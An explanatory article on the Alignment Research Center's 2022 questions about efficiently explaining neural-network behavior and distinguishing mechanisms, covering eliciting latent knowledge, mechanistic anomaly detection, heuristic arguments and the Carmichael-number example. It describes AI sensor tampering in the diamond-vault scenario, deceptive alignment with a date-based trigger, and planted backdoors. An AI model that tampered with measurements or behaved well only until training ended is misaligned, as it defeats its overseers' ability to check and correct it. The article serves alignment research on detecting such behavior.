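# Can AI behavior be efficiently explained, and its causes told apart? The Alignment Research Center's two questions

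## The camera-tampering problem and why ARC asks first whether a solution can exist

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In late 2022 its founder, Paul Christiano, put two questions about neural networks near the center of its work. Can researchers find an explanation of a network's behavior using about as much computation as it takes to train and run the network? And when two mechanisms inside a network can lead to the same output, can researchers always find an efficient test to determine which one did?

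On 16 December 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano stated both questions as conjectures, hoping the answer to each was yes. Its follow-up, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, works through the second. At the time, Christiano had no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case and no compelling counterexample to either. Both questions grew out of a thought experiment about a diamond.

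### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a building called the SmartVault that uses sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor, a trained model, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. A planner searches over many sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. People judge which forecast videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments.

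Most of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, which is why the owner wanted an AI system. Some stop the thief, while others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture. The forecast footage shows a diamond on its pedestal in every case, so the planner gives all these plans the same score. ARC calls the bad kind sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without making the measured situation good. If tampering is easier than defense, a strong search will tend to find plans that tamper.

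More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. Sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat that defense, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. The 2022 follow-up post describes a worse possibility, in which developers who keep making their measurements harder to tamper with get systems that work well for a long time, then fail abruptly and leave people permanently without control.

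The predictor should be able to help. It correctly predicted the footage through a complicated swap, so something in its computation must reflect the swap, even though nothing in the footage does. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has about the world, not only what the sensors will show. If the owner could get an accurate answer based on that information about whether the diamond is still there, the planner could reject the tampering plans and keep searching as hard as before.

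### Checking for the usual reason

By November 2022, ARC had put nearly all its effort on ELK into one idea, which Christiano described in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The idea starts from a set of training cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. This appearance is a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels in the right arrangement, several cameras that agree, and the same stone from one frame to the next. Some fact about the predictor's weights and inputs must explain that pattern. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that photons keep bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

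Now suppose a thief replaces the diamond between two frames of video with a fake that reflects light the same way. The footage doesn't change, but a stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains it. The footage looks continuous because the thief made a careful copy. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs like this one, on which a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. It differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, because an ordinary input can trigger an unusual mechanism and a model can handle a strange input in the usual way.

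The function f takes an input and returns a number, such as the predictor's score for "the diamond will appear safe". Its value varies around an average, E[f], over the training set. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the gap f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training, and how much from something new.

Developers can apply ARC's proposed rule for doing this without knowing which mechanisms are bad. In the simplest version, N separate reasons can make the diamond appear safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in training. Tampering may be one of them, but the developers have prepared the data carefully enough to trust that bad reasons account for less than a small fraction ε of the effect. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it covers nearly all the training behavior, meaning that its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … +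 p_N). For a new case, the developers look for the plausibly good set that explains the case least. If that set fails to explain the case, they treat the case as suspect.

Suppose that in 90% of the training cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it; in 9.95%, a lock stopped the thief; and in 0.05%, the camera had frozen on an old picture. If ε is 0.1%, the first two reasons qualify as a set because together they cover 99.95% of cases. They don't explain a frozen camera, so the rule flags a new case with one. The rule doesn't flag a new case in which the lock holds, because any set that leaves out the lock covers at most 90.05% and doesn't qualify.

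Real explanations will not divide neatly into a list like this, and ARC hoped to extend the rule to "sub-explanations" that keep some mechanisms of a larger explanation and ignore others. Whether that works depends largely on what counts as a sub-explanation. Selecting terms from a sum is fine, but if a sub-explanation can sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily, it can include or exclude any new case regardless of the mechanism behind it, and the rule no longer separates normal cases from suspect ones.

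The rule also raises false alarms. If ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view, each is rare enough to leave out, so a normal case looks suspect. Christiano thought this was manageable, for instance by using a smaller ε. The problem is worse when the training data contain no robberies. A clever new defense is then as unfamiliar a reason for the diamond to appear safe as tampering, and the rule may flag both.

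A commenter, Vaniver, made this point under the forum copy of Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Vaniver's example was a new cancer drug. Nobody can ask whether the drug cures the disease for the normal reason, because there is no earlier cure to compare it with. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but may be healthy for a new reason.

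ARC had a sketch of how to tell a new defense that works from tampering. In it, the diamond has a pressure plate as well as a camera. If nobody comes or a new defense works, the two readings agree because the diamond is safe. With tampering, they agree only because somebody faked each of them. ARC's amended rule therefore looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for each reading separately on the new input but for as little as possible of their agreement. ARC had mostly set this aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like, so Vaniver's objection still has force for the cases people most want AI for, where the good outcome is itself new.

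ARC hoped the same method would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for an ulterior purpose and then stops. Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, doubted that it would. If a model gives honest answers in training because it reasons that honesty serves its plans, that reasoning is part of the explanation of the training behavior, so the explanation would also cover a later betrayal. Christiano replied that in training the reasoning always ends in "tell the truth". A sub-explanation can replace the whole deliberation with that constant and still account for the training data. This sub-explanation fails on the first input where the model decides to lie, so the rule flags that input.

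### The plan of 2022

All this assumes that somebody has an explanation in hand. ARC's plan in December 2022 came in three steps:

1. Formalize what "explanation" means. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, a step-by-step estimate that later arguments can overturn.
2. Find explanations of important behaviors that are specific enough to separate a real diamond from a faked picture of one.
3. Check whether a particular instance of the behavior occurs because of a given explanation.

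Christiano called all three very difficult. There was at least some intuition that the first and third should be possible, and the December post predicted significant progress on them within six months. The second had "no simple intuitive story", which made it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

Although finding explanations was the riskiest step, ARC planned to put closer to 30% than 70% of its research into finding them, or into arguments that nobody can find them in general. Christiano's reason was that it is far easier to discuss whether researchers can find explanations once they have a better definition of one. In November, about a third of ARC's research went to formalizing what an explanation is, and about another third went to detecting anomalies given an explanation.

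The second step is still the doubtful one. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". ARC has meanwhile taken up the more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*, of estimating a model's behavior better than random sampling can.

### Arguing from the worst case

ARC's way of working comes from the ELK report, where Christiano and colleagues describe research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it would fail. The builder may argue that this world is impossible or that training would still turn out well there. If the argument succeeds, the breaker looks for another counterexample. Otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. Both may leave details vague as long as they could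 fill them in if the other asked.

In the report's first round, the builder suggests adding a "reporter" to the predictor, an extra component that answers questions, and training it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answers. The builder hopes it will then answer honestly about harder scenes. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, and that the two graphs differ. Two reporters would then fit the training data equally well, because they give the same answers on easy scenes. One translates the predictor's variables into the human's, and the other reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the footage has been faked in a way people can't detect, the second reporter answers that the diamond is there, because a person would think so. The builder has no argument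 that training would produce the first reporter instead of the second, so the strategy fails.

This verdict holds even though real networks are messier than Bayes nets. The breaker's world is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy meant to work in the worst case has to work there. A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows it is wrong. Cases where people would disagree about whether tampering had happened don't qualify.

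Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for such a strict standard. First, methods that work on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, perhaps with little warning and no time to develop new ones. Second, the worst case might be easier to work on, since researchers can test an idea in an afternoon by arguing through simplified examples instead of waiting for experiments on messy systems.

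ARC was aiming for what Christiano calls a decisive solution. Its proponents would write down robust assumptions about machine learning, prove that their method has certain desirable properties under those assumptions, and argue convincingly that these properties remove the existing reasons to fear that AI may deliberately disempower people. A single exotic counterexample matters so much to ARC because a proof about every network that meets the assumptions fails if one such network misbehaves, however unlikely anyone is to build it. The closest ARC has come to such a counterexample involves tests for prime numbers. The follow-up post concedes that an example like this may interest only theorists, and that practical questions, such as how to measure failures or make algorithms degrade gracefully, would remain open either way.

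The standard can rule out methods that would have worked on every system anyone actually trains. Christiano expected decisive solutions to account for a minority of ARC's total impact, but he considered them "plausibly possible", and aiming for them seemed to him a healthy way to do research.

### What the answers would change

The question about telling mechanisms apart is the more fundamental of the two. If some predictors forecast tampered footage by a mechanism that no efficient test can distinguish from the normal one, then ELK in its original form can't be solved for those predictors. Even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complex scenes, training could not produce a reporter that could determine whether people are safe, because there would be no efficient method for it to learn. Interpretability research, which tries to understand networks from the inside, would face the same obstacle.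 ARC would have to give up on fully general mechanistic anomaly detection and look for something special about tampering. For instance, it might try to make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than the intended task.

Christiano guessed that if the answer to the second question is yes, and researchers understand why, a similar argument would more likely than not show that explanations can be found too. ARC therefore approached the first question mainly by working on the second.

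It might also be feasible to distinguish causes but not to find explanations, which would leave the three-step plan without its middle step. Christiano listed what would remain if the other steps worked: algorithms that find explanations in practice though not in every case, solutions to the other parts of the problem, a precise goal for interpretability with a way to measure progress toward it, and concrete hard cases for others to study. ARC requires less of an explanation than most interpretability work does, since the explanation need not be small or readable, so a failure here would probably be bad news for that field too. If any decisive solution were clearly impossible, Christiano thought ARC should change how it does research and shift strongly toward experiments.

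### A shell game?

In the December post itself, Christiano raised the objection that ARC might have merely moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". If so, solving the other two steps would leave that difficulty in place, and nobody should expect the benefits just listed.

Christiano replied that the difficulty would at least have changed in nature. People have usually thought alignment is hard partly for philosophical reasons, because nobody can define what they want from the AI. With a formal definition of explanation and a procedure for verifying one, finding explanations becomes a search problem with an objective a computer can easily evaluate. Christiano held that this addresses part of the fundamental difficulty even if the search is intractable.

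This answer is fair, but it depends on the first step, because without the definition there is no search problem. In 2022 ARC had only a working idea of what that definition would be. Even a well-posed search problem may be hopeless, so the reply justifies the plan as research without giving a reason to expect a safe vault at the end.

Ramana Kumar argued in the forum comments that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that the diamond will look safe, that "knows" the diamond is not safe, and whose forecast still has the usual explanation. Kumar argued that knowing the diamond is gone already rules out the usual explanation, so no case could meet all three conditions. ARC would then have solved ELK by defining knowledge in terms of explanations.

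Christiano first answered that the plan could fail at many points that have nothing to do with the word "know". There might be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to check whether an explanation applies to an input, too many sub-explanations to avoid constant false alarms, or no efficient way to find any of them. The plan also rests on a looser philosophical claim that if every small heuristic argument that explains the training behavior also applies to the current input, then the model does not know that anything odd is going on. Christiano thought this claim could be tested too. Critics can look for cases where a model intuitively knows of a difference that no heuristic argument captures. Better still, they can drop the word "know" and look for a trained model that pursues a coherent, complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no heuristic argument separates the plan from normal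 operation. Once the method exists, researchers can also try it on networks with deliberately planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and see whether it detects them.

The second of these tests answers Kumar in principle, since it describes a possible failure without using the disputed word. It was much less useful in 2022, because anyone who offered such a model would have had to show that *no* heuristic argument tells the two cases apart, and nobody could say exactly what a heuristic argument was. Christiano partly conceded this, comparing the problem to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge before the first is done. The follow-up post acknowledges a similar danger with "distinct mechanisms". Because the term is undefined, researchers might change what it covers to avoid an inconvenient example. By 2026 Christiano was calling ARC's work a "specific and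 falsifiable technical bet", and he saw a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

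## Can the explanation of a model's behavior be found as cheaply as the model?

An explanation of a model's behavior, in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) sense, has to work from the model's weights and the distribution of inputs alone. Once training is over, the weights are fixed, and they produce the model's outputs regardless of how they came about. In November 2022 ARC therefore set aside explanations that appeal to training. One such explanation is that a predictor often forecasts a diamond on its pedestal because its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put.

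ARC wanted an explanation weaker than a proof. If a predictor simulates physics atom by atom, nobody expects to prove that a diamond present in one frame will probably be present in the next. ARC's main candidate was the heuristic argument, though it thought causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, might also work.

### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, built heuristic arguments on a single default rule. Someone who knows the averages of two quantities X and Y, but nothing about how they are related, should estimate the average of their product as

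E[XY] = E[X] E[Y].

The presumption holds until somebody points out a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated much the same rule in 2012.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how it works. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N. But they are slightly related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but it is more likely than a random number to be divisible by odd primes such as 3 and 5, which lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

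The same reasoning also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1. This estimate is overturned by the single observation that one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

A probability from a heuristic argument allows for bad luck but not for connections the argument overlooked. The default rule gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers solve a³ + b³ = c³, but none do. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

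A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, even when the set is empty. It needs a set because no single argument is conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to raise the estimate and Bob gives a reason to lower it, the program has to combine the two reasons.

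One of their examples is a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. The default rule gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being on, so the estimated probability that the output is 1 is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, so they tend to be on together. An argument that accounts for this should move the estimate toward the true value, 25%.

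The paper lists six properties of a good estimator. It should return the right value for constants, add up estimates consistently, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, ignore the order and repetition of arguments, and presume independence by default. In 2022 its authors knew of no estimator with all six. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), proposed the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

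ARC's best attempt in 2022 was cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and higher-order correlations forward through a computation. It can return impossible values, such as a negative variance. Suppose five quantities y₁ to y₅ each have variance 1, each neighboring pair has covariance 0.9, and we treat the covariances nobody has calculated as zero. The variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ then comes out as 5 − 7.2 = −2.2.

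Even a perfect estimator can become less accurate when given a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the true value. Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can usually do so by choosing which arguments to give it.

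### Why a large sample is not an explanation

The obvious alternative to explaining a model's behavior is to run the model on many random inputs and count how often the behavior occurs. Christiano and colleagues conceded that for common events this is often more convincing. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time, even if we have overlooked some connection.

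Sampling is impractical for very rare events, however. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while for many circuits a heuristic argument can do it in exponentially less time. ARC cared even more that sampling estimates a probability without explaining it, and works equally well on a program that nobody understands.

The paper calls reasoning from samples inductive and the kind ARC wants deductive. Suppose the quantity is a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, and somebody calculates 1,000 of them and gets 7 each time. Someone reasoning inductively would conclude that the other terms are probably 7 as well. A deductive estimator changes its estimate for only the 1,000 calculated terms, which hardly changes its estimate of the total. To change that estimate further, someone has to find out why the terms equal 7.

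ARC could not turn this distinction into a definition. A program that samples counts as a heuristic estimator under a literal reading of the paper. Banning randomness would not help, because a program could sample at fixed points that only look random, which would reveal just as little about the cause.

An explanation's length matters too. If a circuit with n input bits always outputs 1, checking all 2ⁿ inputs proves it. The authors accept this as an explanation but a terrible one, since each check seems to come out right by coincidence. They suggest log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π| as a rough score for an argument π about a fact φ, where Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability the estimator gives φ after seeing π, and |π| is the length of π. With n = 20 and base-2 logarithms, having no argument scores about −20, while the exhaustive check scores about −1,000,000. They thought the exact formula unreasonable, because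 not every step of an argument is equally surprising, but some penalty for length is needed. Otherwise a list of everything the model does would count as a good explanation of it.

### Finding a glider

Christiano worked through a complete example in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, published in December 2022. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors.

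Some scientists who don't know the rule watch two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors fired independently, the pattern "A, then B 100 steps later" would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see it on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what it looks like.

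They train a model that turns random bits into sensor readings, and the model reproduces the surplus. Suppose it fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, then applies the rule for 1,000 steps and reports what happens at A and B. Why does this computation produce the pattern so often?

The crudest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. If each cell starts with a 10% chance of being alive, the argument gives a 5% chance after one step, which is correct, and about 0.75% after two, which is much too low because live cells cluster by then. It also doesn't account for the stable debris that builds up on the grid. More importantly for the scientists, it can't explain the surplus, because if all cells are independent, then so are A and B.

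A better argument adds a particular chain of events:

1. With a probability of about 0.004% per cell, the starting grid happens to contain the five live cells of a glider. On an empty grid this shape reappears every four steps, one square to the right and one square down.
2. The crude argument already implies that the cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, applying the rule takes it through A and then, 25 × 4 = 100 steps later, through B.

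The estimate rises to about 0.004% of steps, which is forty times the estimate that assumed independence and two-fifths of the observed rate. It's still poor, because it leaves out gliders that form later, which makes it too low, and underestimates the debris in their way, which makes it too high. ARC didn't fix these errors because the argument already identifies the mechanism.

The same argument can be used to test a single case. It relies on two events, that the five cells appear and that nothing gets in their way. When the pattern occurs, a program can check the model's grid in that run to see whether both events happened. If they did, a glider caused the pattern. If one glider crossed A and a different one crossed B, the sensor readings are the same, but the check fails. Nobody has to understand from the argument that a glider is a shape made of five cells, which matters if the model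 has trillions of parameters instead of a simple grid.

Mark Xu, a coauthor of the paper, gave an example of Christiano's point about deceptive alignment in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. In his example, an AI checks the date each morning and behaves well if it is before day 50, and training stops at day 40. Any argument for its good behavior in training has to include the claim that this check always came out the same way, and that claim becomes false on day 50.

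The glider test can be too strict, because it rejects gliders that come from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting them. The scientists would want to count those gliders too, but the argument assumes that a glider formed by chance in the starting grid. A clever new defense of the diamond would fail in a similar way. Alignment Research Center researchers hoped that the approach they had sketched for the camera and the pressure plate would also fix this problem. They did not know whether every heuristic argument allows a check like the glider test, though they thought that cumulant propagation did.

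### The case for a cheap search

In the glider example, Christiano supplied the explanation himself. ARC needs an algorithm that finds an explanation for any model, and the search can succeed only if one exists.

The evidence that an explanation usually exists comes from mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the number too seriously, since they had no formal standard to guard against their own bias. They also conjectured that any regularity mathematicians observe has a heuristic explanation. The 2024 paper states this idea as a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it.

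Even if that is right, it doesn't mean explanations are easy to find. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. There is a heuristic argument for this pattern, but Christiano and colleagues believed that many decades passed before anyone recognized the argument.

The Alignment Research Center's post of 16 December discusses how much computation it would take to find an explanation. Its argument starts from Christiano's claim, made in reply to the shell-game objection, that a formal definition would turn the task into a search with a computable objective. Researchers could then use the same methods that find models, including gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error.

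The next premise is that an explanation of a model's behavior need not be larger than the model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Perhaps an argument for why it associates the words "happy" and "smile" needs no more than 175 billion parameters either. If so, an exhaustive search through possible explanations would take no longer than an exhaustive search through possible models, because there would be no more explanations to try than models. This also assumes that checking an explanation takes about as long as testing a model.

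Local search is a more realistic way to find models than exhaustive search. It tries random small changes to a model and keeps those that improve it. Here the size premise has to hold at every step. Given a good explanation of the current model, the change that updates it for the next model must be no larger than the change to the model. This is a stronger requirement than a limit on total size, because a small adjustment to the weights might leave the behavior intact but require a completely different explanation. The search for explanations would then fall behind the search for models.

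Christiano had no argument that covered gradient descent, the method developers actually use, but he thought it "very plausible" that a solution for local search would carry over to it.

### When the explanation is larger than the model

Christiano didn't believe the size premise as stated, and the Game of Life shows why. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits, but some correlation in it might depend on how a particular pattern of 250 cells behaves. At one bit per cell, there are 2²⁵⁰ such patterns and only 2²⁰⁰ 200-bit sets of rules. An exhaustive search for the explanation would therefore have about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) times as many candidates to try as a search for the rules. The gap has no upper limit, because the same short rules can run on a grid of any size.

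His revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it combined. Gliders produce a noticeable correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to turn up often by chance, so a search that generates random patches of cells will come across them about as quickly as the model does. Gliders appear at a rate of 0.004% per cell, or roughly one for every 25,000 cells. The search can even take less computation than a single run of the model.

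The repair works for gliders because they arise at random in the model, so a random search can find them the same way. The conjecture holds in general only if every structure an explanation needs corresponds to some work done in training or running the model, and a search can repeat that work with about as much computation. Christiano called this plausible but did not prove it.

After generating a glider, the search must also recognize that it explains the readings. This requires the verifier, which ARC did not have. The glider model also generates its whole world from random bits, whereas real models learn from data about a world outside them. Later objections start from this difference.

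### A lower bar than readable explanations, in most respects

ARC places heuristic arguments between formal proofs and interpretability as ways of analyzing a network. Formal proofs are certain and a machine can check them, but finding them may be infeasible even for simple properties of very small models. Interpretability researchers usually look for explanations that people can understand, but some networks may not work in a way people can understand. A heuristic argument need not be certain or understandable to people.

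Christiano therefore called finding explanations a relatively unambitious goal for interpretability. In the Alignment Research Center's December post, he imagines a neuron that represents a model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. Researchers confirm by experiment that the model forecasts faces when the neuron is on, and that the neuron turns on when they would expect a person to be there. If the neuron really captures the belief, it also distinguishes real people from faked footage. Christiano did not expect to find anything this simple. But if the belief is spread over many neurons in a complicated way, interpretability researchers and ARC both have to find that arrangement, and only the interpretability researchers have to make it comprehensible. He expected most approaches to interpretability to supply what ARC needs if they succeeded.

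For the same reason, ARC's plan still has to solve some of the field's core problems.

ARC's goal may be harder to reach in one respect. Christiano acknowledged that an explanation people find convincing might not be a formally valid heuristic argument. In his own example, the two experiments on the neuron sample the model's behavior, which gives inductive evidence that ARC's deductive estimators are meant to do without. An interpretability researcher could reasonably stop after those experiments, but ARC would still have to derive from the weights why the neuron turns on when it does and why faces follow.

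## Can two different causes of the same output always be told apart?

Suppose a circuit C, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, runs two smaller circuits A and B on the same input x, and outputs 1 if at least one of them does:

C(x) = A(x) or B(x).

C can output 1 because of A or because of B, and researchers can tell which by running A and B separately. Tractability of discrimination is the conjecture that whenever two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output, researchers can efficiently find a discriminator, an algorithm that identifies which mechanism produced the output on a given input.

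In the Alignment Research Center's 16 December 2022 post, Christiano first stated the conjecture for actions that keep people safe and actions that only fake the sensor readings. He expected that if keeping people safe gets steadily harder, fakes will eventually outnumber real successes, so a strong search must be able to tell them apart. If no efficient algorithm can do this, a model could not learn to report tampering even from perfect labels, so he considered this a deeper problem than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

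In the forum comments, Christiano described what a counterexample would look like. It would be a function that outputs 1 on more than a tenth of random inputs. The only simple argument that it does so would rely on a hidden property that about a tenth of inputs have, and every input with the property would give 1. But nobody could efficiently check whether a given input has the property.

### Two readings of the question

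In a comment collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish" could mean either of two things:

1. For any given model, an efficient discriminator exists.
2. An efficient algorithm exists that takes any model and produces a discriminator for it.

The second claim implies the first and is closer to what ARC needs, because developers must actually find a discriminator for their own predictor. Christiano agreed, but thought the second claim was false as it stands, because someone could scramble a model's code. He preferred a weaker version in which the algorithm also receives a hint, provided the hint is no harder to learn than the model. He still cared most about the first claim, because he thought doubts about it were the main reason to doubt the second, and that understanding why discriminators exist would probably help in finding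 them.

### The number 561

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from testing whether a number is prime. To test n, the Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

The number 561 passes because of a fact about primes: if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, so the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since 561 is the product of the three primes, a⁵⁶¹ and a also leave the same remainder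 on division by 561.

A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides n twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. If n is prime, this is trivial, because its only prime factor is n itself. For 561, it holds only because all three prime factors happen to meet the condition. So a prime and 561 give the same output for reasons that have little in common.

The Miller–Rabin test tells them apart. It starts from aⁿ⁻¹, which should leave remainder 1, and keeps halving the exponent, so that each step takes a square root of the last result. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. With n = 561 and a = 2:

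- 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1.
- 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1.
- 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67.

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. A prime modulus allows only 1 and −1 as square roots of 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The extra root exists because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, and 67 is equivalent to 1 modulo 3 and 11 but to −1 modulo 17.

The parts of this example correspond to the parts of the vault problem:

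| Prime numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| A number n | A plan of action |
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera |
| n is prime | The diamond is really there |
| n is a Carmichael number | The plan tampers with the cameras |
| A search for a number that passes and has some further property | A search for a plan that looks good and can be carried out |
| The Miller–Rabin test | A discriminator |

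Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers might never come across one. But a search may well return one if the further property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, just as a planner may return a tampering plan when real defenses are hard to find.

### Turning the weak test into the strong one

Good primality tests exist, so the example satisfies Benton's first claim, but it is still a problem for the second. Training might produce a predictor that works like the Fermat test without leading to anything like Miller–Rabin. The stronger test is also more complicated, so learning it separately could be much harder than learning the weak one. People had the Fermat test for many years before they had a robust one. In the Alignment Research Center's follow-up post, Christiano observed that a general method for strengthening the test would seem to yield knowledge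 about primes that nobody had until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers, which he called "a tall order".

Christiano wanted a short set of instructions for modifying the Fermat test, such as "randomize these parts", with fewer parameters than the test itself. He thought this most plausible for a randomized version of another method, the AKS test. If n is prime, then (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ are equal as polynomials once every coefficient is replaced by its remainder on division by n. Expanding (a + X)ⁿ in full would take too long, so the test sets Xʳ = 1 for some small r, which keeps the polynomials short. If n isn't prime, the two polynomials will probably differ. The calculation resembles the Fermat test with a + X in place of a, which makes an automatic conversion easier to imagine, but Christiano didn't have one. Even a short conversion wouldn't settle the question, because one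 of the two tests might be much easier to learn by gradient descent than the other.

### The 20% estimate

Other examples favor the conjecture. One uses a large square table of numbers, most of them zero. Its determinant is a sum with one term for each way of choosing a nonzero entry from every row so that no two entries share a column. The determinant can be zero because no such choice exists or, far more rarely, because the terms happen to cancel. Replacing the nonzero entries with new random numbers and recalculating the determinant shows which cause applies. The result is zero again if no such choice exists, and almost certainly nonzero if the terms had cancelled by chance.

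Christiano knew of no case in which two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no one knew how to tell them apart. He also found it odd that hidden structure could affect a circuit's output without being detectable. But the determinant and the primality tests weaken that intuition. The determinant depends on a valid choice of entries, and the primality tests depend on a factorization, but neither structure is ever explicitly computed.

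He had two larger reasons for doubt. The first was that a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and much else. Such a claim is unlikely from the start, and a short search that finds no counterexamples is only weak evidence for it. The second was the missing conversion of the Fermat test. In the follow-up post, he guessed that there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Nobody had yet written down such a version, but the chance was high enough for him to keep the question a priority.

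### If the answer is no

Failure would block ELK and interpretability, and it would also affect several other approaches to alignment. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, and in amplification, people answer hard questions with the help of many AI assistants. Both would have to search for hypotheses that people can follow. If the best predictors are opaque, these methods face the ELK problem again, though they may fail only by producing weaker systems. In recursive reward modeling, AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. This could succeed if people and their assistants can protect the sensors against attackers who use predictors that the defenders can't safely use. Christiano thought this was very plausible but depended on further assumptions. He also thought the problem might stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

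A commenter objected that this is a failure of capability, not alignment. If the training data contains no Carmichael numbers, a model can't be expected to recognize one, and the solution is more data. The commenter added that an AI can't deliberately use a method of tampering it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the predictor correctly predicts that a Carmichael number will pass, because it runs the test, and a search over many candidates can exploit that prediction. This answers the objection about risk, but not whether the result should be called an alignment failure. Christiano accepted that someone might not call it that, but said the AI would still be competently disempowering people. Both found the scenario bizarre and hoped someone could prove it impossible for models of the real world.

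Christiano outlined three approaches that might work even if some mechanisms are indistinguishable.

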